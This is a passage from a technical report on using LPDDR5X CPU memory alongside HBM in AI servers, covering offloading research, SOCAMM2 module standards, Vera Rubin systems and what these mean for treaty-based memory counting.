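Offloading thus adds almost no time to a training step when the batch is large, but takes up most of the step when the batch is small. If only a little text fits in HBM at a time, developers can often avoid this slowdown by having the GPU process several small batches and add up their gradients before running the optimizer once.

The LPDDR5X solves the memory problem in this example but adds no significant computing power. Training the model on 600 billion tokens (20 per parameter) would take 600,000 steps of 90 seconds each, or about 625 days on one superchip. Fine-tuning an existing model on a few billion tokens would take days. Offloading therefore helps most with smaller jobs, or when a developer has few GPUs. A full NVL72 rack has 13.8 TB of HBM and could hold the 480 GB without LPDDR5X.

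### SuperOffload's results on Grace Hopper

Lian and colleagues tested this way of training on GH200 superchips. Older offloading programs, designed for slow PCIe connections, left the GPU idle for 40 to 50% of each step. One of them, ZeRO-Offload, already kept the optimizer states in CPU memory. But the CPU didn't start updating the weights until it had all the gradients, and the GPU was then idle until it had all the new weights.

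One way SuperOffload reduces the waiting is by letting the CPU start updating as soon as some gradients arrive. Normally the CPU needs all the gradients first because it has to check them for invalid numbers and scale them down if they are too large overall. With SuperOffload, it checks them later and reverses the update if the check fails. In a test on a model with 175 billion parameters, run on 16 superchips, reversals were common in the first 1,000 steps, but only 93 of the next 79,000 steps needed one. Each reversal took about two seconds.

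The program also groups data into 64 MB blocks before sending it, because small transfers can slow the link to 50 GB/s. It keeps the optimizer states for the last few blocks in HBM so that the GPU does not have to wait for the CPU to finish them. It sends gradients as 4-byte rather than 2-byte numbers, which doubles the traffic. In the 30-billion-parameter example, the extra traffic would add about 0.13 seconds in each direction. The program uses the larger numbers because sending 2-byte numbers and converting them on the CPU took about twice as long overall as converting them on the GPU and sending the 4-byte versions.

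On one GH200 with 96 GB of HBM and 480 GB of LPDDR5X, the largest model that fitted in HBM alone had 3.5 billion parameters. Offloading to the LPDDR5X raised the limit to 15 billion with ZeRO-Offload and 25 billion with SuperOffload. On 16 GH200s, SuperOffload reached 200 billion, 4.4 times the limit for Megatron, a system that splits a model across the HBM of many GPUs.

SuperOffload also trained models about twice as fast as ZeRO-Offload on average, and up to 2.5 times as fast. It was even up to 67% faster than training in HBM alone, for models small enough to fit there. One reason is that the CPU updates weights while the GPU is still running the backward pass. The other is that moving the optimizer states out of HBM makes room for activations, which the GPU would otherwise have to discard and recompute. Recomputing them typically reduces its speed by about a third. A B200 has twice as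 much HBM as the GPU tested and would run short less often, so the 67% may not carry over to it.

Lian and colleagues have released the program as open source, and PyTorch's *SuperOffload* page lists the GB200 among the machines suited to this approach. An HBM-only count would record 96 GB for the test machine whether it trained a model with 3.5 billion or 25 billion parameters.

### Why generating text needs HBM

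Inference has two phases. During prefill, the model processes the user's whole text at once. During decoding, it writes its answer one token at a time. The model stores intermediate results for all the text so far in the KV cache so that it does not have to process that text again.

*DAK* (Lin, Guo and Lin, 2026) points out that the GPU must read all the weights and the accumulated KV cache to decode each new token. This makes LPDDR5X a poor place to store the weights. The 30-billion-parameter model has 60 GB of weights at 2 bytes each. A B200 can read its HBM at up to 8 TB/s, so one pass over the weights takes at least 7.5 milliseconds, which allows up to 133 tokens per second for each user. If the weights are in LPDDR5X, one pass takes at least 133 milliseconds, and the limit falls to 7.5 tokens per second.

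The GPU can serve many users with each pass. With 100 users at once, the slower version could in principle produce 750 tokens per second in total, though each user would still get only 7.5. That speed might be acceptable for jobs that nobody is waiting for, such as summarizing a large archive.

A mixture-of-experts model is divided into many parts and reads the weights of only a few of them for each token. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) describes one such model, Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion per token. At 2 bytes per parameter, its weights take 470 GB, which would just fit in the LPDDR5X of the largest Grace. Reading the 44 GB needed for one token takes about a tenth of a second over the link, so a single user could get up to 10 tokens per second. A model of the same size that used all its weights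 for each token would generate about one per second. The advantage shrinks with many users, because their tokens need different parts of the model.

### Splitting the weights between the two memories

A GPU can also keep most of the weights in HBM and a small share in LPDDR5X, and read from both at the same time. Lin and colleagues built DAK to do this. If C is the amount of data needed per token and x is the share of it in LPDDR5X, the reading time is the longer of two times:

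time from LPDDR5X = x × C ÷ link bandwidth

time from HBM = (1 − x) × C ÷ HBM bandwidth

The fastest split is the one where both finish together. On a GH200, with 450 GB/s for the link and 4,000 GB/s for the HBM, that share is

x = 450 ÷ (450 + 4,000) ≈ 10%

The table gives the highest possible reading speed for several splits, worked out from these formulas.

| Share of the data in LPDDR5X | Combined reading speed |
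|---|---|
| 0% | 4,000 GB/s |
| 10% | about 4,440 GB/s |
| 25% | 1,800 GB/s |
| 50% | 900 GB/s |
| 100% | 450 GB/s |

A tenth of the data can therefore move to LPDDR5X without slowing the GPU, and in theory this makes the GPU slightly faster. If more data moves, the link limits the speed. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model serving 32 requests of 1,024 tokens each on a GH200 needs to keep 40% of its data outside the HBM. By the same formulas, the GPU could read that model's data at no more than 1,125 GB/s, a little over a quarter of the speed of HBM alone.

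Most earlier programs copied data into HBM shortly before the GPU needed it. This takes up HBM bandwidth and some space, and Lin and colleagues estimate it can slow a GH200's HBM by up to 10%. DAK instead sends the data straight to small memories inside the GPU's cores.

If more than eight of the GPU's cores read directly from CPU memory at once, their requests clogged the GPU and slowed its access to HBM, so DAK limits the number of requests. Data from CPU memory also bypassed the large cache that the GPU's cores share. In one test, the GPU fetched the same 98 MB so many times that the link carried 1.64 GB. DAK avoids this by fetching such data once and passing it to all the cores that need it.

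Lin and colleagues tested DAK on a GH200 with models of up to 30 billion parameters. With 10% of the 30-billion-parameter model in LPDDR5X and eight requests at a time, DAK read data at 3,300 GB/s. Other researchers had measured about the same speed from a GH200's HBM alone, so keeping a tenth of the model in LPDDR5X slowed reading little or not at all. DAK was up to three times as fast as programs that copy data first. In tests where the model and its KV cache actually exceeded the HBM, DAK was 1.06 to 1.83 times as fast as vLLM, a widely used inference program.

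Large batches relax the 10% limit for some of the weights. With 512 requests at a time, the GPU does so much arithmetic on each weight that the link has time to deliver more of them. Large batches don't help with the KV cache, because each request has its own. DAK therefore sets the share of data to offload separately for each type of calculation. This was about 1.5 times as fast as using the same share for every type, as long as less than 60% of the data was in LPDDR5X.

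Schieffer and colleagues tested a smaller case of the same problem. Operators can split Nvidia's GPUs into slices that work like separate small GPUs. The smallest slice on their GH200 had 12 GB of HBM, but the 16-bit version of Llama 3 8B needs 16 GB. An operator can give the model a larger slice and waste part of it, or use the smallest slice and put the rest of the data in LPDDR5X.

To compare the options, Schieffer and colleagues calculated a score:

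score = speed relative to a whole GPU ÷ (α + share of memory wasted + share of cores wasted)

The operator chooses α, which makes waste count heavily in the score at 0 and speed matter more as it rises. For Llama, offloading to LPDDR5X scored best at α = 0 but not at 0.1. At α = 1, a whole GPU scored best. Offloading still scored best at 0.1 for a database search program that needed the extra memory only briefly.

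The small slice was an unusually favourable setting for LPDDR5X. The slice received only about an eighth of the HBM's bandwidth (406 gibibytes per second), so the link to the LPDDR5X was not much slower than the slice's own HBM. Even so, offloading the model's weights made sense only for an operator who cared far more about avoiding wasted hardware than about speed.

### KV cache that can wait

The KV cache offers more opportunities for offloading than the weights do, since the GPU does not need all of it all the time. Its size per token follows from the design of the model:

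bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The KV cache stores two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with 8 KV heads of 128 numbers each. At 2 bytes per number, its cache needs 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes, or about half a megabyte, per token. A text of 128,000 tokens takes 66 GB. Some newer models compress the cache. DeepSeek-V3, for example, needs 70 kilobytes per token.

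When a user pauses a conversation, the GPU does not need the conversation's KV cache until the next message arrives. The cache for a long document that several people ask about during the day is also unused between questions. The server can store these caches in LPDDR5X and load each one when a new question comes in, so the GPU has to process only the new text.

*Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* calculates the ratio of cached tokens to new ones above which loading the old cache takes longer than processing the new text. For Qwen3-235B, the paper puts this threshold at 7.8 with an H100 and PCIe, and at 41.5 with the faster link of a GB200. The second figure is too high because it assumes the link carries 900 GB/s in one direction. With the correct 450 GB/s, the threshold is about 21.

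The median ratio in real workloads was far higher, at about 100 in a collection of chatbot conversations and about 5,000 for questions about long documents. So in most of these cases, the GPU would spend more time waiting for the link than computing.

Loading the cache is still much better than having none, because a threshold of 21 also means that loading one token's cache takes about one twenty-first as long as recomputing it. For a document of 65,000 tokens, the cache for Qwen3-235B is about 12.5 GB, which the link could deliver in 0.03 seconds. Recomputing it would take almost 0.6 seconds at the GPU speed the paper assumes. The GPU is idle for part of the time, but the user gets an answer sooner.

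Nvidia reports a similar benefit from its own tests. In conversations with Llama 3 70B, a GH200 with the KV cache in Grace's memory produced the first token of an answer up to twice as fast as an H100 server with an ordinary x86 CPU. Both systems offloaded the cache, so the gain comes from the GH200's faster link between CPU and GPU.

Offloading is harder when the conversation is active, because the GPU then needs the cache for every token. An early attempt on Grace Hopper made use of the fact that a model works through its layers in a fixed order. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Pie*, moved the KV cache of some layers to LPDDR5X while the GPU was busy with others, and brought it back just before the GPU needed it. If a model has n layers and m of them are in LPDDR5X, the GPU never has to wait as long as

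m × time to swap one layer ≤ n × time to compute one layer

Moving m of a model's n layers increases the space available for KV cache by a factor of n ÷ (n − m). In a model with 40 layers, moving 8 would give the other 32 a quarter more room, and swapping would add no delay if moving one layer takes no more than five times as long as computing one.

Pie starts with nothing in LPDDR5X and adds more while monitoring the link. It stops when the link is full, swapping takes longer than computing, or the extra memory no longer speeds up the work. Xu and colleagues report up to 1.9 times the throughput and as little as half the latency of vLLM at the time. Pie could also match vLLM's performance with as little as 60% of the GPU memory. The gains come from serving more requests at once, so they disappear when the GPU is already computing at full capacity.

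*SuperInfer* (2026) moves whole requests instead of layers. When HBM runs short, inference programs usually make new requests wait. SuperInfer temporarily moves the KV cache of requests that are ahead of their deadlines to LPDDR5X and gives the freed HBM to requests that are about to miss theirs. It groups small pieces of cache into large transfers and sends data in both directions over the link at once. On a GH200, this raised the share of requests that received their first token on time by up to 74.7%.

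A third approach leaves most of an active conversation in CPU memory and brings only the parts that matter for the next token into HBM. This reduces the traffic enough to make long texts practical, but it can exhaust the capacity of the LPDDR5X. Xiao, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *OasisKV*, calculate how much CPU memory such a system would need on a GB300 NVL72 rack. For each request, HBM holds 2,064 tokens of KV cache and a summary of the rest that is one-sixteenth the size of the full cache. CPU memory holds the full cache:

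CPU memory ÷ HBM = 131,072 ÷ (2,064 + 131,072 ÷ 16) ≈ 12.8

With texts of 131,072 tokens, each gigabyte of HBM used in this way therefore needs 12.8 GB of CPU memory. A rack with 15 TB of HBM left after loading the model would need 192 TB of CPU memory to use all of that HBM. The GB300 rack has at most 17.3 TB of LPDDR5X, and the operating system and other programs need some of that.

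## 2025 and 2026: from Nvidia's own SOCAMM to the shared SOCAMM2 standard

Nvidia soldered the LPDDR5X in its Grace servers to the board because this type of memory needs short, clean connections to the processor. If a memory package fails and the server has no spare memory to switch to, the owner may have to replace a whole board with a CPU and two GPUs on it. Soldering also means the amount of memory can't be changed after the board is built. A removable SOCAMM2 module addresses both problems and lets companies buy and ship LPDDR5X separately from the server.

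### Why LPDDR5X does not fit an ordinary memory slot

At 9.6 gigabits per second, a data line carries a new bit about every tenth of a nanosecond. A signal travels about 1.5 centimetres along a circuit board in that time, so a 10-centimetre line has six or seven bits on it at once. Where the line passes through a connector or changes shape, part of the signal bounces back and distorts other bits. Neighbouring lines also interfere with each other.

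Rambus, which makes support chips for memory modules, cites these effects to explain why manufacturers could not simply put LPDDR chips on the upright modules that servers use for DDR5. The connections would be much longer than in a phone, and at this speed even small wiring flaws can make the signal unreadable.

LPDDR's low voltage saves energy but also makes it harder to deliver power across a server board. The memory runs on less than 1 volt, so losing a few hundredths of a volt between the power supply and the memory matters more than it would at a higher voltage. The current may have to cross a large board in a server, whereas in a phone it travels only a tiny distance.

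### How a compression-attached module works

The usual DDR5 server module, an RDIMM (registered dual in-line memory module), stands upright with one edge in a slot. A SOCAMM2 (small outline compression attached memory module) lies flat on the board, and fasteners press the contacts on its underside against a matching grid on the board. This keeps the path from the memory to the board very short, and the module can sit close to the CPU.

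A grid also has room for many more contacts than an edge does. Elektor's *DDR5 Memory Module Sockets* lists 288 contacts for a DDR5 slot, spaced 0.85 millimetres apart. With half on each side of the card, they take up about 12 centimetres. TrendForce, citing the Korean newspaper ETNews, gives 694 contacts for SOCAMM2. At the DDR5 spacing, an edge with that many contacts would be almost 30 centimetres long, while the SOCAMM2 module is 9 centimetres long.

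Of those contacts, 128 carry data, twice as many as on an RDIMM. The rest carry power, commands and other signals, or connect to ground. With the usual formula, the module's bandwidth is

128 × 9.6 ÷ 8 = 153.6 GB/s

To deal with the power problem, manufacturers put voltage regulators on the module, where they can correct for the voltage lost in the connector's contacts. TTI's *Amphenol FCI (ACS) LP DDR5 SOCAMM Connectors* lists a maximum current of 1 amp per contact and a maximum initial resistance of 50 milliohms. At those limits, a contact would lose 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 volts, a tenth of the half-volt that drives the data lines in Micron's LPDDR5X. With regulators on the module, the board can also supply power at a higher voltage, which takes less current for the same power.

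Installing or removing a module in this connector takes no pushing or pulling force. The connector is rated for only 25 cycles, but a server owner would rarely change the memory that many times.

### How SOCAMM2 compares with a DDR5 server module

The RDIMM column below uses the modules that Micron chose for its own comparisons.

| | SOCAMM2 | DDR5 RDIMM |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Flat on the board | Upright in a slot |
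| Contacts | 694 | 288 |
| Data width | 128 bits | 64 bits |
| Speed per data pin | up to 9.6 Gb/s | 6.4 Gb/s |
| Bandwidth | up to 153.6 GB/s | 51.2 GB/s |
| Area | 14 × 90 mm | about three times as large |
| Power for 128 GB | about one-third of the RDIMMs' | two 64 GB modules |

SOCAMM2 has three times the bandwidth of this RDIMM, mostly because it has twice as many data pins. Two RDIMMs together have the same 128-bit width as one SOCAMM2 and deliver 102 GB/s, so SOCAMM2 is only 50% faster than the pair.

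Even that lead may be temporary. According to AMD's *A Look Ahead* (2026), the next RDIMMs should run at more than 8 gigabits per second per pin, and MRDIMMs, a related type of DDR5 module, should reach 12.8. Two MRDIMMs would then deliver about 205 GB/s, a third more than one SOCAMM2.

The savings in power and space are more likely to last. Micron (2026) says a 128 GB SOCAMM2 uses one-third the power of two 64 GB RDIMMs, which together have the same capacity and data width. Samsung advertises "more than 70% better power efficiency" than DDR5 RDIMMs, a similar saving if that means 70% less energy for the same work. But The Asia Business Daily's *Next-Generation Memory 'SOCAMM' Rises... Fierce Three-Way Race Among Samsung, SK, and Micron* (2025) gives 45% for a Samsung SOCAMM module, so the figure evidently depends on which products the maker compares. Anjam's test of soldered LPDDR5X in a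 Grace Hopper system, described earlier, makes a large saving plausible.

Flat modules are also easier to cool with metal plates that carry liquid, and leave more room for air to flow. But LPDDR5X takes longer than DDR5 to start delivering data after a request. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung introduces SOCAMM2 LPDDR5X memory module for AI data centers* argues that this delay matters less for AI than for video games, because AI programs move large amounts of data in parallel.

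### From laptop modules to Nvidia's SOCAMM

The idea of pressing LPDDR modules onto a board predates Nvidia's SOCAMM. In December 2023, JEDEC (2023), the memory industry's standards body, published JESD318, a standard for modules called CAMM2. It covers both DDR5 and LPDDR5X and is used mainly in laptops. Avnet, an electronics distributor, lists an LPDDR5 CAMM2 connector with 644 or 666 contacts and room for up to 128 GB. The laptop industry had therefore already worked out how to make LPDDR replaceable, and the server version needed a narrower shape and parts that could run around the clock.

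South Korean media reported in February 2025 that Nvidia was developing such a module with memory makers. The following month, Micron (2025) confirmed that it had developed SOCAMM with Nvidia for the GB300 superchip and said the module was already in volume production. Each module held 128 GB in four packages of 16 dies, for a total of 64 dies of 2 GB each.

This first SOCAMM was Nvidia's own design and worked only with Nvidia hardware. Each data pin ran at up to about 8.5 gigabits per second, which gave the module a maximum bandwidth of about 137 gigabytes per second.

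### The reported withdrawal from GB300

Two months after Micron's announcement, ZDNet Korea reported that Nvidia had postponed SOCAMM until Rubin, its next generation of servers. T0@st's *NVIDIA Reportedly Postpones SOCAMM Rollout; Could Debut with Next-gen "Rubin" AI GPUs* relays the claim that Nvidia notified Samsung, SK hynix and Micron on 14 May.

The change reportedly involved the whole circuit board. Nvidia had planned a new board for GB300, code-named Cordelia, with two Grace CPUs, four Blackwell GPUs and SOCAMM modules. Nvidia then went back to Bianca, the GB200 board with soldered LPDDR5X.

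The press gave several reasons:

- ZDNet Korea reported data loss on the Cordelia board, trouble getting rid of heat from the SOCAMM modules, and continuing difficulty in producing enough working Blackwell chips.
- The Financial Times, as summarized in 3DTested's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating*, reported that two suppliers had problems installing the new board.
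- Wccftech, drawing on DigiTimes, blamed Nvidia's short time between products as well as problems with SOCAMM.

These accounts rely on unnamed sources, and some contain mistakes. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia postpones disruptive new SOCAMM memory tech*, for example, describes GB300 as a product for workstations rather than servers, although Micron's announcement was about AI servers. The evidence is stronger for the outcome than for its causes. The built-in LPDDR5X in Lenovo's GB300 rack is consistent with a return to the older board. The reported causes could all be true, since a new board with a new kind of memory would be hard to debug on a tight schedule.

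The memory makers were working on a replacement by then. According to TrendForce, Samsung's 2025 sustainability report describes SOCAMM2 as already developed, although the first version had not yet reached full-scale production. SOCAMM2 kept the 694 contacts but raised the maximum speed per data pin to 9.6 gigabits per second. It was also meant for companies other than Nvidia, so JEDEC would have to standardize it.

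### JESD328 and whether JEDEC has published it

In October 2025, JEDEC announced that it was "nearing completion" of JESD328, the SOCAMM2 standard. The announcement describes the module's shape and three main technical features.

JESD328 would support the full LPDDR5X data rate, up to 9.6 gigabits per second per pin, "where platform signal integrity allows", so a server maker whose board has longer or noisier connections would have to run the same module more slowly.

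Another is a Serial Presence Detect (SPD) device, a small chip that stores information about the module even when the power is off. A server reads it at startup to find out what memory it has and how to run it. JEDEC plans for the SOCAMM2 version to also provide telemetry, meaning readings from the module while it works. JEDEC already had a standard, JESD406-5, for what these chips record on LPDDR5X modules, and TechPowerUp describes it as covering laptop CAMM2 modules too. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's homegrown memory design is almost standardized and ready for everyone* lists the SPD device as an addition that Nvidia's original SOCAMM did not have. Inspectors could perhaps use the chip to identify modules under a treaty.

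The third feature is a set of qualification tests meant to show that modules are reliable enough for data centres. The announcement includes no numerical targets, such as a maximum failure rate.

JEDEC does not appear to have announced the publication of JESD328 by early December 2026, though there are signs that it approved the standard. In November 2025, The Asia Business Daily wrote that SOCAMM2 was still waiting for approval by JEDEC's board, and in April 2026 AMD called it "recently JEDEC approved". Rambus also describes SOCAMM2 as a JEDEC standard. JEDEC itself referred to "today's LPDDR5X SOCAMM2 modules" in April 2026 but did not mention publication.

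The most likely explanation is that JEDEC approved the design in late 2025 or early 2026 and that manufacturers build to it. The difference between approval and publication could matter for a treaty, because a legal definition of SOCAMM2 that relied on JESD328 would need a final text that all the parties could read.

### Modules from Micron, Samsung and SK hynix

All three major memory makers were showing SOCAMM2 modules by late 2025. In October, Micron began sending customers 192 GB samples (Micron, 2025). Shim writes in *Samsung-Nvidia, SK hynix-Intel partnerships open new fronts in chip rivalry* that Samsung and SK hynix displayed their own modules at a Korean trade show on the day Micron announced this. Samsung said in December that it was supplying samples to customers.

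Mass production started the next spring. Micron (2026) announced in March that its 192 GB module was in high-volume production for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems and for servers with only Vera CPUs. SK hynix (2026) followed in April with a 192 GB module, also for Vera Rubin. By then, Micron had begun sampling a 256 GB version.

The table shows how these modules grew. The SOCAMM2 die count assumes that the module still has four packages of 16 dies. Micron's figures for the 256 GB module fit this, since its new dies hold 4 GB and its largest LPDDR5X packages hold 64 GB.

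| Module | Dies | Maximum bandwidth | Time to read it all | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOCAMM, 128 GB | 64 × 2 GB | 137 GB/s | 0.9 s | Micron: volume production, March 2025 |
| SOCAMM2, 192 GB | 64 × 3 GB | 154 GB/s | 1.3 s | Micron: high-volume production, March 2026; SK hynix: mass production, April 2026 |
| SOCAMM2, 256 GB | 64 × 4 GB | 154 GB/s | 1.7 s | Micron: samples, March 2026 |

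Module capacity doubled in a year, while bandwidth rose by an eighth. A 256 GB module holds as much as seven 36 GB HBM4 stacks but delivers only about a twentieth of the bandwidth of one stack.

Micron's own performance claims also concern capacity. In October 2025 it wrote that more memory could cut the wait for the first word of an answer by over 80%. The test behind that figure used Grace Hopper superchips, which have soldered LPDDR5X, so it is evidence for keeping the KV cache in CPU memory rather than for SOCAMM2 specifically.

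For the 256 GB module, Micron projected that the wait would fall from 0.28 to 0.12 seconds if a CPU had 2 TB of LPDDR5X instead of 1.5 TB. The example has 16 users of Llama 3 70B, each with a text of 500,000 tokens. This model has 80 layers and 8 KV heads of 128 numbers, so at 2 bytes per number the caches would take

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 500,000 × 16 ≈ 2.6 TB

That is more than either amount of memory, so with each added gigabyte the server has to recompute less of the cache or fetch less of it from slower storage. With shorter texts or fewer users, everything would fit in 1.5 TB and the larger modules wouldn't provide this benefit.

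Eight 256 GB modules provide the 2 TB in this example. However, Nvidia later reduced the memory in its Vera Rubin superchips because too little LPDDR was available, according to TrendForce, cited in Telecompaper's *Nvidia adjusts Vera CPU design to address memory supply shortfalls*.

It is less clear how Nvidia divides its orders. The Asia Business Daily's *Collaboration with Nvidia from Development Stage, Early Securing of SOCAM 2 Supply* reported in December 2025 that Samsung had won half of Nvidia's SOCAMM2 orders for 2026, but did not attribute the figure to either company. Production was still growing late in the year. Wang (2026), in *SK Hynix ramps up SOCAMM2 as material shortages push up PCB prices*, cites a South Korean report that SK hynix was ordering more circuit boards for the modules while material shortages raised board prices.

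The modules also need supporting chips, which memory makers can buy from other companies instead of designing their own. Rambus sells a set for LPDDR5X SOCAMM2 with an SPD chip and two kinds of voltage regulator, rated at 12 and 3 amps.

### AMD's plans and the problem of memory errors

AMD plans to support SOCAMM2 in 2027 with a server CPU code-named Verano. It belongs to the sixth generation of AMD's EPYC line, in which other models will use DDR5. AMD intends to pair Verano with its Instinct GPUs in complete AI racks, much as Nvidia pairs Grace with its own GPUs. Two competing chip designers would then use LPDDR5X in their AI servers.

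AMD expects DDR5 to remain the standard in most servers, partly because of error protection. AMD writes that even the improved LPDDR5X modules do not yet protect against errors as well as DDR5 modules do. It expects the LPDDR5X modules to initially suit mainly data centres whose software can cope with hardware failures.

This matches Grunzke's criticism of Grace. A removable module makes repairs cheaper, but it does not stop a failed chip from crashing the program that was using it. AI developers may tolerate these crashes better than banks, since a training program can save its progress regularly and restart from the last saved point. Memory makers are working on adding extra chips inside the packages, and CPU designers can add more error correction to the CPU's memory controller.

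Heat and cost are open questions too. A SOCAMM2 packs dozens of dies into a small area, and heat was one of the reported reasons for withdrawing the first version. Mass production for Vera Rubin suggests that Nvidia and its suppliers now consider the problem manageable. Tom's Hardware points out that LPDDR5X is not inherently cheaper than DDR5 and that the new module adds to the cost, so a buyer has to recover the difference by using less power or reusing the memory.

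### LPDDR6 modules

JEDEC (2026) announced in April that it was developing a SOCAMM2 standard for LPDDR6, the successor to LPDDR5X. It had published the basic LPDDR6 standard in July 2025 and was adding features for data centres.

One of these would increase capacity by giving each die fewer data lines. An LPDDR6 die can use 24 lines, but the new options let it use 12 or 6. With 6 per die, 24 lines could serve four dies instead of one. Each die would deliver data more slowly, but total bandwidth would stay the same and capacity would quadruple.

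JEDEC also mentions a "512 GB density" but does not say whether this is the capacity of one module. If so, it would be twice that of Micron's largest SOCAMM2. Another planned feature would let a data centre choose how much memory to set aside for data such as error-correction codes. That could help with the weakness AMD describes, but it would reduce usable capacity.

LPDDR6 modules were still in development in October 2026. Design & Reuse's *Rambus Advances Power-Efficient AI Infrastructure with Industry-Leading PMIC Designed for LPDDR6 SOCAMM2* reports that Rambus was sending its main customers samples of a power chip for these modules. A treaty that added "LPDDR5X SOCAMM2" to its list of counted memory would therefore need new wording within a few years. A definition that covered any generation of LPDDR in a server module would last longer.

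### What a shared standard changes

Nvidia could already buy soldered LPDDR5X from several companies, but the owner of a finished board could not replace one maker's memory with another's. With SOCAMM2, a server owner should be able to buy modules from Micron, Samsung or SK hynix and use them in the same machine, as with DDR5. Other CPU designers can also adopt the module without Nvidia's permission, and a larger market gives memory makers more reason to produce it.

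The standard also weakens the link between the number of processors and the amount of memory. Each Grace CPU comes with at most 480 GB of LPDDR5X, so the maximum amount in a data centre's Grace systems can be calculated from the number of CPUs. Micron sells SOCAMM2 modules from 48 to 256 GB. A CPU with eight of them could have anything from 384 to 2,048 GB, and its owner could change the amount later.

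The modules are easy to transport. A hundred of the largest hold 25.6 TB, more than all the HBM in a GB300 rack. Laid side by side, they would cover about an eighth of a square metre.

However, a SOCAMM2 module works only in a board with the right connector and a CPU that can control LPDDR5X, and for now few servers have both. Inspectors could therefore still calculate an upper limit on the SOCAMM2 memory in use by counting the module positions in those servers and multiplying by the largest capacity on sale. That limit rises whenever a larger module comes out, even if no one installs a new server. Between October 2025 and March 2026, it rose by a third, from 192 to 256 GB per position.

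## 2026: Vera Rubin, racks of CPUs alone, and the LPDDR5X shortage

Vera, the CPU that Nvidia designed to follow Grace, takes SOCAMM2 modules instead of soldered memory. Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet lists up to 1.5 TB of LPDDR5X and up to 1.2 TB/s of bandwidth. Both figures fit eight 192 GB modules running at full speed:

capacity = 8 × 192 = 1,536 GB

bandwidth = 8 × 153.6 ≈ 1,229 GB/s

Vera can hold about three times as much memory as Grace. It can also read that memory about 2.4 times as fast, mostly because it has 1,024 data pins instead of 512. Nvidia also claims roughly twice the bandwidth of a conventional CPU with DDR5 at half the memory power. That works out to a quarter of the power per GB/s, a more modest figure than the one-eighth it claimed for Grace.

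A Vera Rubin superchip combines one Vera CPU with two Rubin GPUs. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, the bandwidth of the NVLink-C2C link between the CPU and GPUs has doubled to 1.8 TB/s, or 900 GB/s in each direction. Reading all 1.5 TB of Vera's memory over this link takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for Grace's 480 GB, because capacity has grown faster than bandwidth.

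The GPUs' own memory has also become much faster. The formula for splitting a model's weights between the two memories gives the share that can sit in LPDDR5X without slowing the GPUs. With 38,500 GB/s of HBM bandwidth for the two Rubin GPUs, that share is

x = 900 ÷ (900 + 38,500) ≈ 2.3%

On a GH200 it was about 10%. Vera's extra capacity is therefore more useful for optimizer states and idle KV caches than for the weights of a model that is generating text.

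### Memory in the Vera Rubin systems

A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack connects 36 of these superchips. Nvidia's current product page lists up to 54 TB of LPDDR5X and 20.7 TB of HBM4 for the rack. A GB300 rack also has 20.7 TB of HBM but at most 17.3 TB of LPDDR5X, so a treaty that counted terabytes of HBM would count the two racks as equal.

The page lists the rack's HBM bandwidth as 1,400 TB/s, or 19.2 TB/s per GPU. In June, Nvidia's Vera Rubin datasheet still listed 1,580 TB/s for the rack and 22 TB/s per GPU. Amir (2026) reported the change at the end of October in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. SemiAnalysis had expected the first GPUs to reach about 20 TB/s, slightly more than Nvidia now promises. Nvidia had asked for HBM4 that ran well above the standard's speed to keep up with a rival AMD chip, and the memory makers struggled to deliver it.

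The 36 CPUs add about 44 TB/s of LPDDR5X bandwidth, which Nvidia has not revised.

Nvidia also sells smaller systems with Rubin GPUs and a rack that contains only CPUs. The amounts of the two memories vary a lot between them:

| System | Rubin GPUs | Vera CPUs | HBM4 | LPDDR5X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 36 | 20.7 TB | up to 54 TB |
| Vera Rubin NVL4 | 4 | 2 | 1.1 TB | 1.5 TB |
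| HGX Vera Rubin NVL8 | 8 | 1 | 2.3 TB | 1.5 TB |
| HGX Rubin NVL8 | 8 | none (x86 CPUs) | 2.3 TB | server maker chooses the CPU memory |
| Vera CPU Rack | none | 256 | none | up to 400 TB |

### A rack of CPUs for agents and reinforcement learning

The Vera CPU Rack would add nothing to an HBM-only count, although it can hold more than seven times as much LPDDR5X as an NVL72. The 400 TB figure for its capacity is rounded up from 393 TB, the total for 256 CPUs with 1,536 GB each. A footnote gives the recommended capacity as 200 TB, which is close to what the rack would hold with 96 GB modules. Nvidia lists the rack's total memory bandwidth as up to 300 TB/s.

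Nvidia designed the rack to run ordinary software for AI agents. An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps using software tools. It may write a program, run it and use the result to choose the next step. A GPU generates the code, but a CPU compiles it, runs it and returns the result to the model. The code usually runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage faulty code can do. If the CPU takes long, both the user and the GPU have to wait.

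Reinforcement learning needs many more of these environments. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, such as fixing software bugs, and a program scores each attempt. The developer then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nvidia writes that at scale, thousands to millions of environments run in parallel, often with a CPU core each.

A full rack has 22,528 cores, so it can run about that many environments at once. Each would have about 17 GB of memory with the largest modules and about 9 GB in the configuration Nvidia recommends. Many programming tasks need no more than 9 GB, which helps explain the recommendation. By Nvidia's own measurements, Vera runs such work up to 1.8 times as fast as leading x86 CPUs.

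The rack can thus contribute to training an advanced model without holding any of the model's weights. It would be a poor replacement for GPUs, because its total bandwidth, equal to that of about 16 Rubin GPUs, is split among 256 CPUs with far less arithmetic power.

Nvidia delivered the first Vera CPU systems to Anthropic, OpenAI, Oracle's cloud business and SpaceXAI. It expects large customers to install CPU racks next to NVL72s. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026) describes a 40-rack system with 1,152 Rubin GPUs. Those GPUs fill 16 NVL72 racks, and the other 24 racks hold CPUs, storage, networking equipment and a separate type of inference chip. In the NVL72 racks, the Vera CPUs schedule work and direct KV cache data to where the GPUs need it.

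### Why Nvidia reportedly halved the memory

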